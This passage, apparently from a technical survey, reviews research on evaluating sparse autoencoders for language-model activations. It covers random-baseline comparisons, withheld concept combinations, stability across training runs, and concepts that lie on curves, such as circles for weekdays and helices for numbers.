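Another experiment failed in a way that is easier to detect. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained ReLU SAEs on sums of 256 directions in 64 dimensions, with about four to eight present at a time. In most settings, some directions appeared only when a "parent" direction was present, as "Detroit" appears only with "US city". In theory, the best dictionary for two such concepts under the sparsity penalty merges them, as in the earlier example of feature absorption. Plascencia wanted to find the settings at which merging replaces correct recovery.

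None of the 200 training runs found all 256 directions, and no atom met the definition of a merged pair. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches reached the required cosine of 0.95. Plascencia then ran another 3,300 fits with a faster training method and a wider range of settings, and again found no full recovery and no merging. A third of these fits had only 128 atoms, so they couldn't have found all the directions. Doubling the length of training in one setting changed almost nothing.

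The reconstructions were nevertheless almost perfect, with a squared error far below 1% of the states' squared length, because so many atoms were active. In every setting of the main experiment, an average of at least 75 atoms were active for each state, in a space with only 64 dimensions. A sum of that many atoms can reproduce almost any vector, wherever the atoms point. Some of the 75 may have contributed almost nothing, because Plascencia counted every atom with a coefficient above one hundred-millionth. Counting active atoms would still have revealed this failure immediately, but not the failure of BatchTopK in the other experiment, where the SAE used about 20 atoms, as it should.

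Plascencia tested only the oldest kind of SAE, with fairly weak penalties and a single random set of true directions. The result is a reason to be cautious about reconstruction scores, but it doesn't show that newer SAEs fail in the same way.

### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

For a real language model, nobody has a list of true directions to compare with the atoms. Korznikov and colleagues instead asked how well an SAE scores when part of it is random. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 atoms for 2,304 dimensions, and trained three restricted versions alongside ordinary SAEs:

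- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms stay at random directions, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only the atoms and activation thresholds learn.

The researchers used four measures. The first was explained variance. The second, interpretability, was how accurately a language model's description of an atom predicted which of 100 passages would activate it. The third was probing, which finds the single atom that best separates two groups of texts, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. The fourth was editing. For example, they replaced some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The editing score averages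 success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

The headline scores for the baselines and the trained SAEs were 0.79 and 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing. But these figures take the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline achieved all four. For BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active atoms, the separate results were:

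| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, and an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on editing, because it never makes the intended change but always leaves the other facts alone. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder kept almost nine-tenths of the trained SAE's advantage on probing but only a quarter of its advantage on editing. At a later layer of Gemma, and in the one layer of Llama-3-8B tested, the baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs on editing, but those SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than an edit that does nothing.

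Probing and interpretability scores both depend on when an atom is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder baseline has a fully trained encoder, which helps explain its good probing score. Neither measure tests the direction that an atom adds to the sum, so neither can support a claim about additive reconstruction.

Another explanation for the frozen encoder's probing score is that, among 73,728 random activation patterns, some will separate any two groups of texts fairly well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a dictionary's size alone can inflate probing scores.

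The soft-frozen decoder seems to be the strongest evidence against SAEs, since it matched the trained SAE at editing with atoms that stayed near their random starting directions. But an atom only has to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can still move considerably. An atom that started at $a$ can become $0.8a + 0.6f$, where $f$ is a true direction orthogonal to $a$. Its cosine with $f$ is then 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. If four atoms with unrelated starting points all move this far towards the same $f$, their sum is $2.4f$ plus a random part of length 1.6, and the cosine of that sum with $f$ is 0.83.

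Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any atom starting close enough to reach a given true direction is below $10^{-315}$. But atoms can rebuild a direction together even if none of them reaches it. The team's results with tighter limits on how far atoms can turn suggest that learning the atoms' directions matters. With fixed random atoms, explained variance was 0.43 and the editing score was 0.56. Allowing each atom to turn by up to 18 degrees raised these to 0.69 and 0.68.

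The word "match" also understates how often the trained SAEs did better. Korznikov and colleagues tested 30 comparisons for significance on each measure, with three training runs per version. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

So a good score on these measures is weak evidence that the atoms are right, unless it clearly exceeds the score of a random baseline. This doesn't mean that trained SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs in general. Because frozen versions of TopK also came close to the trained version on Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple setup. That inference goes too far, because if these measures can't distinguish right directions from wrong ones, they can't show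 that TopK's directions in Gemma were wrong.

### Withholding combinations

A correct dictionary should also work for combinations of concepts that were missing from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which a target concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the concept list during training, and only with concepts from the other half during testing. A simple classifier used each state's recovered coefficients to predict whether the target's coefficient was above 0.5.

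An invented example shows why this test is demanding. Suppose three concepts have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, each scaled by a coefficient between 0 and 1, with at most two concepts present at once. The training data contain concept 1 with 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. In these data, the first coordinate is above 0.5 exactly when the coefficient of concept 1 is, so a linear probe that reads this coordinate is always right.

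Now suppose a state contains 0.9 of concept 1 and 0.6 of concept 3. The state is $(0.3, -0.6)$, and the probe wrongly classifies concept 1 as below 0.5. If the coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe is right on only 62.5% of states with this new pair. The state still determines both amounts, because no other amounts of two concepts can produce it. A sparse solver given the three directions will recover them, even though the combination is new.

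Barin-Pacela and colleagues used such a solver as an upper limit. They gave FISTA the true dictionary, a setup they call an oracle. Its accuracy on the withheld combinations stayed at about 97% as they varied the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. They also matched each recovered coefficient with one true concept and averaged the correlations, where 1 is perfect. The paper reports an average for the oracle of at least 0.95 in the results and at least 0.83 in the conclusion. The first figure seems to refer to familiar combinations and the second to withheld ones. Either way, the problem is largely solvable with the right directions.

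The oracle tests also give a rough value for the unknown constant in the formula for non-linear recovery. FISTA began to succeed at about $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions, for $k$ active concepts out of $m$. If this held at a much larger scale, 100 active concepts out of a million would need about 1,840 dimensions, well below the 4,096 of a typical language model. But the tests had at most 200 concepts, so this is a long extrapolation.

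With learned dictionaries, the results depended on scale. For up to 500 concepts, FISTA with its own learned dictionary reached 92% accuracy on withheld combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the states. SAEs did not consistently outperform the probe at any size.

An SAE could fail because its atoms are wrong or because its encoder chooses the wrong ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these causes by keeping each SAE's atoms and changing only how they found the coefficients:

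1. Use the SAE's own encoder.
2. Discard the encoder and run FISTA from zero with the SAE's atoms.
3. Run FISTA with the same atoms, but start from the encoder's coefficients.

All three gave similar results, with correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4 for most SAEs. FISTA with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 when there were not too many concepts. The main problem was therefore the atoms, which had the right lengths but the wrong directions. Changing the strength of the sparsity penalty did not help much.

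TopK was again the exception with 100 concepts, where its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions. With 5,000 concepts, 10 of them present at a time, no method, including TopK, learned good directions. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 atoms, about one of which was correct. TopK activated the right number of atoms, but on average fewer than one of the 10 was correct.

Large dictionaries may still be learnable, because the tests of scale used only 5,000 training states. With 10,000 concepts and 10 active at a time, each concept appears in about five of those states, whereas researchers normally train SAEs on hundreds of millions of activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried up to 100,000 states, but with only 100 concepts. FISTA's own dictionary became almost perfect with 1,000 states, while the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off with correlations around 0.4 and JumpReLU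 got worse. More data alone doesn't seem to fix those SAEs with only 100 concepts, but what happens with many concepts and plenty of data is still an open question.

A stronger encoder doesn't solve the problem either. In a version with three concepts in two dimensions, an SAE with an extra encoder layer recovered the combinations it had seen in training almost perfectly, but it assigned every state with the withheld combination to one of those familiar combinations. Good recovery on ordinary test data therefore doesn't show that an SAE will recognise new combinations.

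On Gemma-2-2B, the small average gains reported earlier were fairly consistent. FISTA's dictionary gave higher accuracy than a TopK SAE on all eight datasets and than a probe on the raw activations on six. These datasets don't withhold any combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that does. The Gemma results show that the solver is practical for a real model, but the evidence for the claim about new combinations still comes from artificial data.

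### Training the same dictionary twice

If the data determine the directions, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting points should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that such SAEs often don't. When they trained an SAE with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their atoms. They saw the same problem in three language models and in several kinds of SAE. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to decompose activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

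In the text-embedding SAEs described earlier, Peng and colleagues found much more agreement, although it fell as the dictionaries grew. The models and dictionary sizes differ, and the rules for counting a match may differ too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts matches in two ways. The looser count includes any atom that has a cosine above 0.7 with some atom in the other SAE. The stricter count pairs the atoms one to one, and includes a pair only if the encoder and decoder agree on it and both cosines exceed 0.7. The paper also ignores the sign of the cosine, so two atoms that point in opposite directions count as a match, even though adding one would have the opposite effect to adding the other.

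Even with these differences, agreement across runs answers part of the challenge from random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues found that one SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after only 5% of its training, when most atoms were still close to their random starting directions, and they suspected that SAEs mainly make small adjustments to random atoms. But suppose two atoms start at unrelated directions $a$ and $b$, and both move as far towards $f$ as the soft-frozen limit allows. They become $0.8a + 0.6f$ and $0.8b + 0.6f$, with a cosine of only 0.36. Atoms that match at 0.7 across runs must usually have moved further than that, towards a direction determined by the data. Most atoms matched at that level, at least in the smaller dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained.

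Atoms that are stable across training runs can still be wrong. In the earlier example of feature hedging, the best single atom was a mixture of two correlated concepts, and every successful run would find the same mixture. Tests of recovery and stability also favour different SAEs. TopK was best at recovering known directions, but Paulo and Belrose found it less stable across runs than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active atoms.

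Unstable atoms, for their part, can reflect something real. Suppose a concept occupies a three-dimensional part of the space. One run might represent it with the three coordinate axes, and another with

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2)$$

These three atoms are also at right angles and have length 1. The two sets span exactly the same space, but the highest cosine between an atom in one set and an atom in the other is 0.67, so none match at the usual threshold of 0.7. A concept whose values lie along a curve could easily produce this kind of mismatch.

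In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each atom would have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable atoms were mostly responsible for rebuilding activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable atoms had little individual effect, and many responded to rare surface details of the text. Losing a typical unstable atom when rebuilding a state should therefore matter less than the low percentage of shared atoms suggests. In artificial data where some concepts occupied several dimensions, different SAEs found the right subspace but divided it into different atoms, so comparisons between runs should cover the subspaces that groups of atoms span as well as the atoms themselves.

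### Adding one word

A dictionary can also be unstable from one input to the next. If "yellow" and "shovel" add, the atoms active for "shovel" should stay active for "yellow shovel", and some atoms for "yellow" should also be active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. They recorded which atoms were active at the noun in sentences like "This is a yellow shovel."

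Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's atoms, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Feature absorption could cause it, if an atom for "yellow shovel" replaced the one for "shovel". But Matryoshka SAEs, whose design reduces absorption, lost atoms in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial states with known directions, where sufficiently large dictionaries mostly kept the old atoms and added new ones, so the loss isn't inevitable. (A TopK SAE can't pass this test even in principle, because it has to drop one atom whenever it adds another.)

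This is evidence against treating a set of active atoms as a list of the concepts in a phrase. It's weaker evidence against the idea that states are additive, for two reasons. First, counting atoms gives an atom with a coefficient of 0.01 as much weight as an atom with a coefficient of 10. Second, in the middle layers, about 60% of the lost atoms had been active earlier in the computation. At the noun itself, most of these had encoder scores near zero rather than strongly negative, so the model may have finished using the information or moved it elsewhere. A more direct test would subtract the state for "shovel" from the state for "yellow shovel" and check whether the difference is the same for other yellow objects.

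Bolik and colleagues also compared the sets of active atoms with human judgements. The sets were slightly worse than ordinary cosine similarity at grouping words into categories such as birds. They were essentially unrelated to how typical people consider each member of a category, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Cosine similarity also does badly at typicality, so this failure probably comes at least partly from the model's states and not only from the SAE.

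### Discovering concepts and rebuilding states

In 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues responded to the growing number of negative results with the paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They think SAEs are most valuable when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. Someone who already has labelled examples of a concept can train a probe or subtract class means, so if an SAE does worse at detecting or changing that concept, it does worse at a task for which better tools exist.

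This is a good defence of SAEs as a source of ideas. Suppose an atom is active mostly on complaints about late deliveries. A researcher can label some new complaints and check whether lateness matters. The answer won't depend on whether the atom pointed in exactly the right direction or would appear in another training run. The researcher might miss some concepts because of instability, but training several SAEs would reduce that risk.

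The defence doesn't extend to additive reconstruction, because any error in a direction goes into the sum. But an SAE can still help with reconstruction. One can use it to find candidate concepts, label examples of the ones that seem real, and then fit new directions to all the labelled concepts by least squares. The SAE's atoms may also be a useful starting point for a better dictionary. In the artificial data with 100 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues started FISTA's dictionary learning from a TopK SAE's atoms, and after about five rounds of updates it did as well as it did after 50 from a random start.

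### A checklist

1. Count the active atoms per state. If there are about as many as dimensions, ignore the explained variance.
2. Make artificial states with the same number of dimensions, atoms and active concepts as the real data, and with unequal frequencies. Report how many true directions the method finds, separately for common and rare ones.
3. Train the frozen and soft-frozen baselines on the same data. For each measure, compare the gap between the trained dictionary and the best baseline with the score for guessing or doing nothing.
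4. Withhold some pairs of concepts from training and test on them. If the method fails, keep its atoms and replace the encoder with an iterative solver to find out which part is at fault.
5. Train at least three times from different random starts. Match atoms one to one, keep the sign of the cosine, and compare the subspaces of atoms that don't match.
6. Add one concept to an input and check that the coefficients of the other concepts stay roughly the same.

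## Handling concepts that take more than one direction

So far, each concept has contributed either one direction times a coefficient or a separate direction for each of its values. Neither form works well for days of the week, colours and dates, whose values have an order or a distance between them. In several models, the states for these concepts lie along a curve or surface, called a concept manifold. Rebuilding such a state takes two or more directions for one concept, and many combinations of their coefficients don't correspond to any value of the concept.

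### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. With $k = 0$ for Monday and $k = 6$ for Sunday, the day contributes

$$f(k) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right) d_1 + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right) d_2$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The seven points average to zero, and their squared lengths add up to 7. Their squared projections onto any one direction in the plane add up to 3.5. One direction therefore explains exactly half the variance, whichever one we choose. It also confuses some of the days. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, both have a coefficient of 0.62 along $d_1$.

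Mixing two valid values can give an invalid one. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday lies $\cos(3\pi/7) = 0.22$ of the radius from the centre, so it is closer to the average of all seven days than to any one day. For a concept that varies along a line, such as how favourable a film review is, the halfway point would be a middling value.

The day vectors can still be added to vectors for other concepts. If a formal tone always contributes the same vector, the state for a formal sentence about Tuesday is $f(1)$ plus that vector, and averaging labelled examples finds all seven day vectors even if nobody knows they lie on a circle. But averaging can't estimate the vector for a day that is missing from the data. Someone who knows about the circle can fit the constant, $d_1$ and $d_2$ to any three days and predict the other four. Leaving out every example of some values is therefore a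 good test of a proposed curve, just as leaving out combinations of values is a good test of additivity.

The coefficients in a sparse autoencoder usually can't be negative, so combinations of two atoms fill only the wedge between them, which is less than half the plane. Covering the plane takes at least three atoms, and three are enough if they point 120 degrees apart, because every point then lies between two of them.

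Using even more atoms lowers the sparsity penalty. With three atoms, one of which points at Monday, the coefficients for a day add up to 1.64 on average, whereas with one atom per day, each day needs only a single coefficient of 1. The penalty therefore pushes an SAE with spare atoms towards learning seven, which is a case of feature splitting. A list of seven day atoms doesn't show that they form a circle.

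### What counts as a two-dimensional concept

Two unrelated one-dimensional concepts also fill a plane, so a plane of activity isn't enough to show that a concept needs two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its space splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

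- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- The feature is a mixture, in which some of the states lie in a lower-dimensional slice of the space. Dog breeds are an example if each breed has its own direction and only one is present at a time.

A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible. The coordinates of the seven days are not independent in any rotation, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible days. The mixture condition needs some tolerance, since a line can always pass through two points. Engels and colleagues therefore measured the largest share of states that fit into a narrow band around a flat slice. For seven exact points on a circle, that share is two-sevenths, or 29%. For seven breeds on seven perpendicular directions, it is at least 86%, because the slice perpendicular to the poodle direction contains the other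 six breeds.

To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions, rebuilt states from one group at a time, and tested the resulting clouds of points. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on these tests, and all three looked circular. The circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was an overall intensity that set the radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret and didn't know why.

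Engels and colleagues then checked whether models use the circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They trained a probe to find the circle in the five largest principal components of the state at the word "Monday". To change the day, they moved the state to the target day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost as much effect as copying in the whole state from a prompt with the target day. So for these prompts, a constant and two directions held nearly all the information about the day that the models used to answer. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the angle determined which day Mistral used.

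Those models are now old, and later work has changed the account of the calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months, rather than moving around the circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 around layer 18, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

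The circle of months is present at the word "August" in every layer, but at the last token, where the model computes the answer, it appears reliably only from about layer 22. This means that a circle can describe how a model stores a date without describing how it calculates with one, and that the right directions for rebuilding a state depend on the layer and the token.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both a size and repeating properties, such as the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the state at a number $a$ as one line plus four circles:

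$$h(a) = b + a\,c_0 + \sum_{T \in \{2, 5, 10, 100\}} \left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) c_T + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) s_T\right]$$

They call this a generalised helix. The numbers 7, 17 and 37 share a position on the circle with $T = 10$, but have different positions on the circle with $T = 100$ and on the line. The formula has nine directions, but only eight contribute because the sine for $T = 2$ is zero at every whole number. The number determines all the coefficients in this additive reconstruction, so only the directions need to be fitted by least squares.

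Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the state at that number with the fitted state for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer for four of their six tasks. The fits in the last two columns have the same number of terms as the helix.

| Task | Whole real state | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial in $a$ |
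|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole state, more than the principal components had, even though those come from the real state. Leaving some numbers out of the fit made no meaningful difference, and a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. But for multiplication by 1.5, the helix had only 66% of the full effect, so the state contains something else that this task uses.

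Adding two helices doesn't add the numbers. On the circle with $T = 10$, the digits 3 and 4 lie at 108 and 144 degrees. The sum of those two vectors points to 126 degrees, the position of 3.5, whereas 7 lies at 252 degrees. To get there, the model needs products of coefficients, as in

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

In GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, the state at the last token fits a sum of three helices, for $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Layers 14 to 18 build the $a + b$ helix from the other two. The researchers couldn't isolate how these layers compute the required products of sines and cosines, but the model still stores the answer as another term in the sum.

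*Close enough?* (2026) describes later work that found similar wave patterns across model families and could predict accuracy on arithmetic from how closely the output state followed them. But a repeating pattern alone is weak evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of language model they examined, and also in how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same data. Yet a linear probe for the last digit did no better than guessing on the LSTM, but scored 85 on the transformer, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

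An embedding can have a repeating pattern without preserving the last digit. For example, an embedding could represent each number by its last digit plus five times its tens digit. The values would repeat a pattern every ten numbers, shifted up by five each time, but 7 and 12 would both become 7, so the value wouldn't determine the last digit. The case for the helix therefore rests much more on the replacement experiments than on the repeating pattern.

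### A sum of curves

If many concepts lie on curves, the additive model needs a more general form. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call theirs an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold of concept $i$, and $f_i$ places that position in the embedding space. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary model with one direction per concept. Otherwise the possible states form a Minkowski sum, which is the set of all vectors made by adding one point from each of several shapes. For example, seven days on one circle and twelve months on another give 84 states from 19 points.

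Bhalla and colleagues distinguish a manifold's dimension from the number of dimensions needed to contain it. A circle has one degree of freedom but lies in a plane, so it needs two directions. In their terms, superposition begins when the dimensions needed to contain each manifold add up to more than the space has.

At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl with hue running around it. But the paper's table of nine concepts lists temperature, age, formality and sentence length as straight lines, which need only one direction and a constant. This is good evidence for curves in some concepts, but it doesn't show that most concepts need them.

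The researchers also steered the model along several of the shapes. They averaged the states in each of 5 to 10 sections of a shape, moved in small steps from one average to the next, and added the change to a prompt's state. The output changed smoothly, for instance from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" or through words for increasing heat. The steps followed straight lines between averages, but a straight line between neighbouring days stays at least 0.90 of the radius from the circle's centre. Comparing this with a straight path from Monday to Thursday, which cuts through the middle of the circle, would have better tested whether staying near the curve matters.

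### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if one fixed, small group of atoms rebuilds every point on it. The group may have no more atoms than the manifold needs dimensions. When an SAE has more atoms than that to spend, it can instead tile the manifold, with each atom active only on part of it. Tiling takes two forms, which the days illustrate:

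| Regime | Atoms for the days | Active on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The two axes of the plane | The same two, in different amounts |
| Shattering | Seven, one per day | One |
| Dilution | Perhaps fourteen, with overlapping ranges | Several, changing gradually from day to day |

Their theorem gives conditions for capturing a manifold that needs $k$ dimensions. Suppose some $k$ atoms span exactly those dimensions, the dictionary's coherence is below $1/(2k - 1)$, and the SAE rebuilds every point with an error of at most $\lambda$. Then an idealised sparse solver using the same atoms captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$. The coherence bound is the same one that guaranteed unique coefficients earlier.

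The solver in the proof can use negative coefficients, but most SAEs can't. This matters a lot for the days, which lie on a circle. A circle has $k = 2$, so the coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, must be below 1/3. Any three vectors in a plane include two whose cosine has an absolute value of at least 0.5, so a dictionary that meets the condition can have at most two atoms in the plane. Two atoms with non-negative coefficients can't cover a circle around the origin.

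If all seven days shared a component of length $\sqrt{2}$ at right angles to the plane, three perpendicular atoms could rebuild them without negative coefficients. The cones that Engels and colleagues found suggest that real models may have such a component. Even then, one atom per day would have a lower sparsity penalty, so training may not favour the three-atom solution even if it is possible.

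To test the theory, the researchers made artificial states from 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions. The shapes were six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. Each state was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus very slight noise. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million states, varying the number of active atoms from 3 to 25. To score a shape, they chose a few atoms whose directions best explained its true contribution, set all other coefficients to zero, and measured how much of that contribution remained.

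Capture was best with about four active atoms. With fewer, the SAEs split shapes among unrelated groups of atoms, and with many more, they diluted the shapes. Even then, capture can't have been complete at the best setting, because the four shapes in a state together need about ten dimensions on average, and so at least ten active atoms. The benchmark is also easier than a language model in one respect, because it has no superposition by the paper's definition. A line segment needs one dimension and a torus four, and all 48 shapes together need 126, just under the 128 available.

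The SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B were of five types and had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. Most explained 84% to 89% of the variance, but none captured the shapes compactly. Including more atoms kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well past the number of dimensions it needed, which is the mark of dilution. For the concept of calendar years, some atoms were active on years with the same last digit, and others on years in the same decade.

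### Finding the atoms that belong together

If a concept is spread over many atoms, those atoms have to be grouped to recover it. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions. This can miss atoms that belong together, because the two axes of a captured circle are at right angles, and the atoms for Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90.

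Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which atoms are active together. They recorded each atom as $s_i = 1$ if active and $s_i = -1$ if not, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active overall. After allowing for all the other atoms, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if atoms $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. In theory, couplings are mostly positive within a captured shape, mostly negative within a shattered one, and mixed within a diluted one. An algorithm then groups atoms that have strong couplings of either sign.

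On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes well when about 8 to 16 atoms were active. On Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracked uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The Ising couplings also did well in a comparison of ways to measure similarity between atoms, as did a simpler measure of how often one atom is active when another is. Similarity of direction did badly. The comparison was small, with only three atoms for each of three concepts.

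Negative couplings also don't show whether a group of concepts forms a curve or is just a list of alternatives. Dog breeds exclude one another just as days do, even if they have no order. A second check must therefore look at the group's geometry, and the researchers did this by looking for a few dominant principal components. Seven days on a circle have two dominant components, while seven unordered, equally common breeds on perpendicular directions have six components of equal size.

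### Which SAE failures this explains

Bhalla and colleagues argue that several well-known failures come from reading SAE atoms one at a time: dictionaries change between training runs, steering with single atoms works badly, and automatic descriptions of atoms are often poor.

The earlier finding that unstable atoms can span reproducible subspaces suggests that this explanation works well for some of the instability. Bhalla and colleagues add that SAEs which disagree about individual atoms agree closely when compared only on inputs from one manifold. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because SAEs that rebuild the same points accurately must preserve much of the same geometry.

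In steering, adding one unit of Thursday's atom to the state for Monday gives a point between Tuesday and Wednesday at 0.45 of the radius, rather than at Thursday. Moving to Thursday also requires removing Monday. Descriptions have a similar problem, since an atom for the last digit of a year makes little sense without the atoms for the decade. The same reasoning applies to feature splitting when the pieces are neighbouring values of one concept.

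But SAEs also fail when no concepts are curved. Most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained failed on artificial data in which every concept was a single direction. Feature absorption and hedging can also occur without curved concepts. Reading the atoms in groups wouldn't correct any of these errors. So although curved concepts can cause the failures that Bhalla and colleagues list, such a failure doesn't show that a curved concept caused it.

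### Dictionaries built for larger shapes

One remedy is to make a group of atoms the basic unit of the dictionary. A grouped, or block, dictionary divides the atoms into sets and applies the sparsity penalty to the length of each set's list of coefficients:

$$\lambda \sum_{g} \|z_g\|$$

The days can be represented by a group of two atoms, $d_1$ and $d_2$, with negative coefficients allowed. Every day then has a penalty of $\lambda$, because $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$. The ordinary penalty on absolute values would be up to 1.41 times as large for the same two atoms. The grouped penalty is no larger than if each day had its own atom, and the group needs two atoms instead of seven. But the user has to choose the group sizes, and a group allows every point in its plane, including the meaningless ones near the centre.

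Another option is to use points on the shape as atoms and rebuild states as weighted averages of them. A single set of points fails for sums of concepts. Each point would have to stand for a whole combination, such as a Tuesday in March, and Bhalla and colleagues proved that such points can't also lie close to the separate shapes. They suggest giving each concept its own block of points, with weights that add up to 1 within the block, or using a Minkowski sum of the kind Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for the image model DINO. With separate blocks, days and months would again need 19 points instead of 84. Averaging still fills in the area between the days, so it allows the halfway point between Monday and Thursday.

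Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, changed what the dictionary rebuilds. Their target is the matrix $xx^{\top}$, which contains the product of every pair of coordinates of $x$. Under their quadratic representation hypothesis, this matrix is a sparse sum of fixed symmetric matrices:

$$xx^{\top} = \sum_i z_i W_i$$

In the simplest version, each $W_i$ comes from one direction $w_i$, and its coefficient is $(w_i \cdot x)^2$. A composite atom combines several such squares. For the days, $(d_1 \cdot x)^2 + (d_2 \cdot x)^2$ equals 1 whichever day is present, so a single composite atom can detect that the input mentions a day. No single linear readout could give all seven days the same non-zero score, because their vectors add up to zero. Projecting the state onto the atom's plane identifies the day.

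Dooms and colleagues report that composite atoms lowered reconstruction error in language models. Autoencoders with different structural assumptions learned different atoms but recovered the same subspaces, which fits the idea that a subspace is more stable than its axes.

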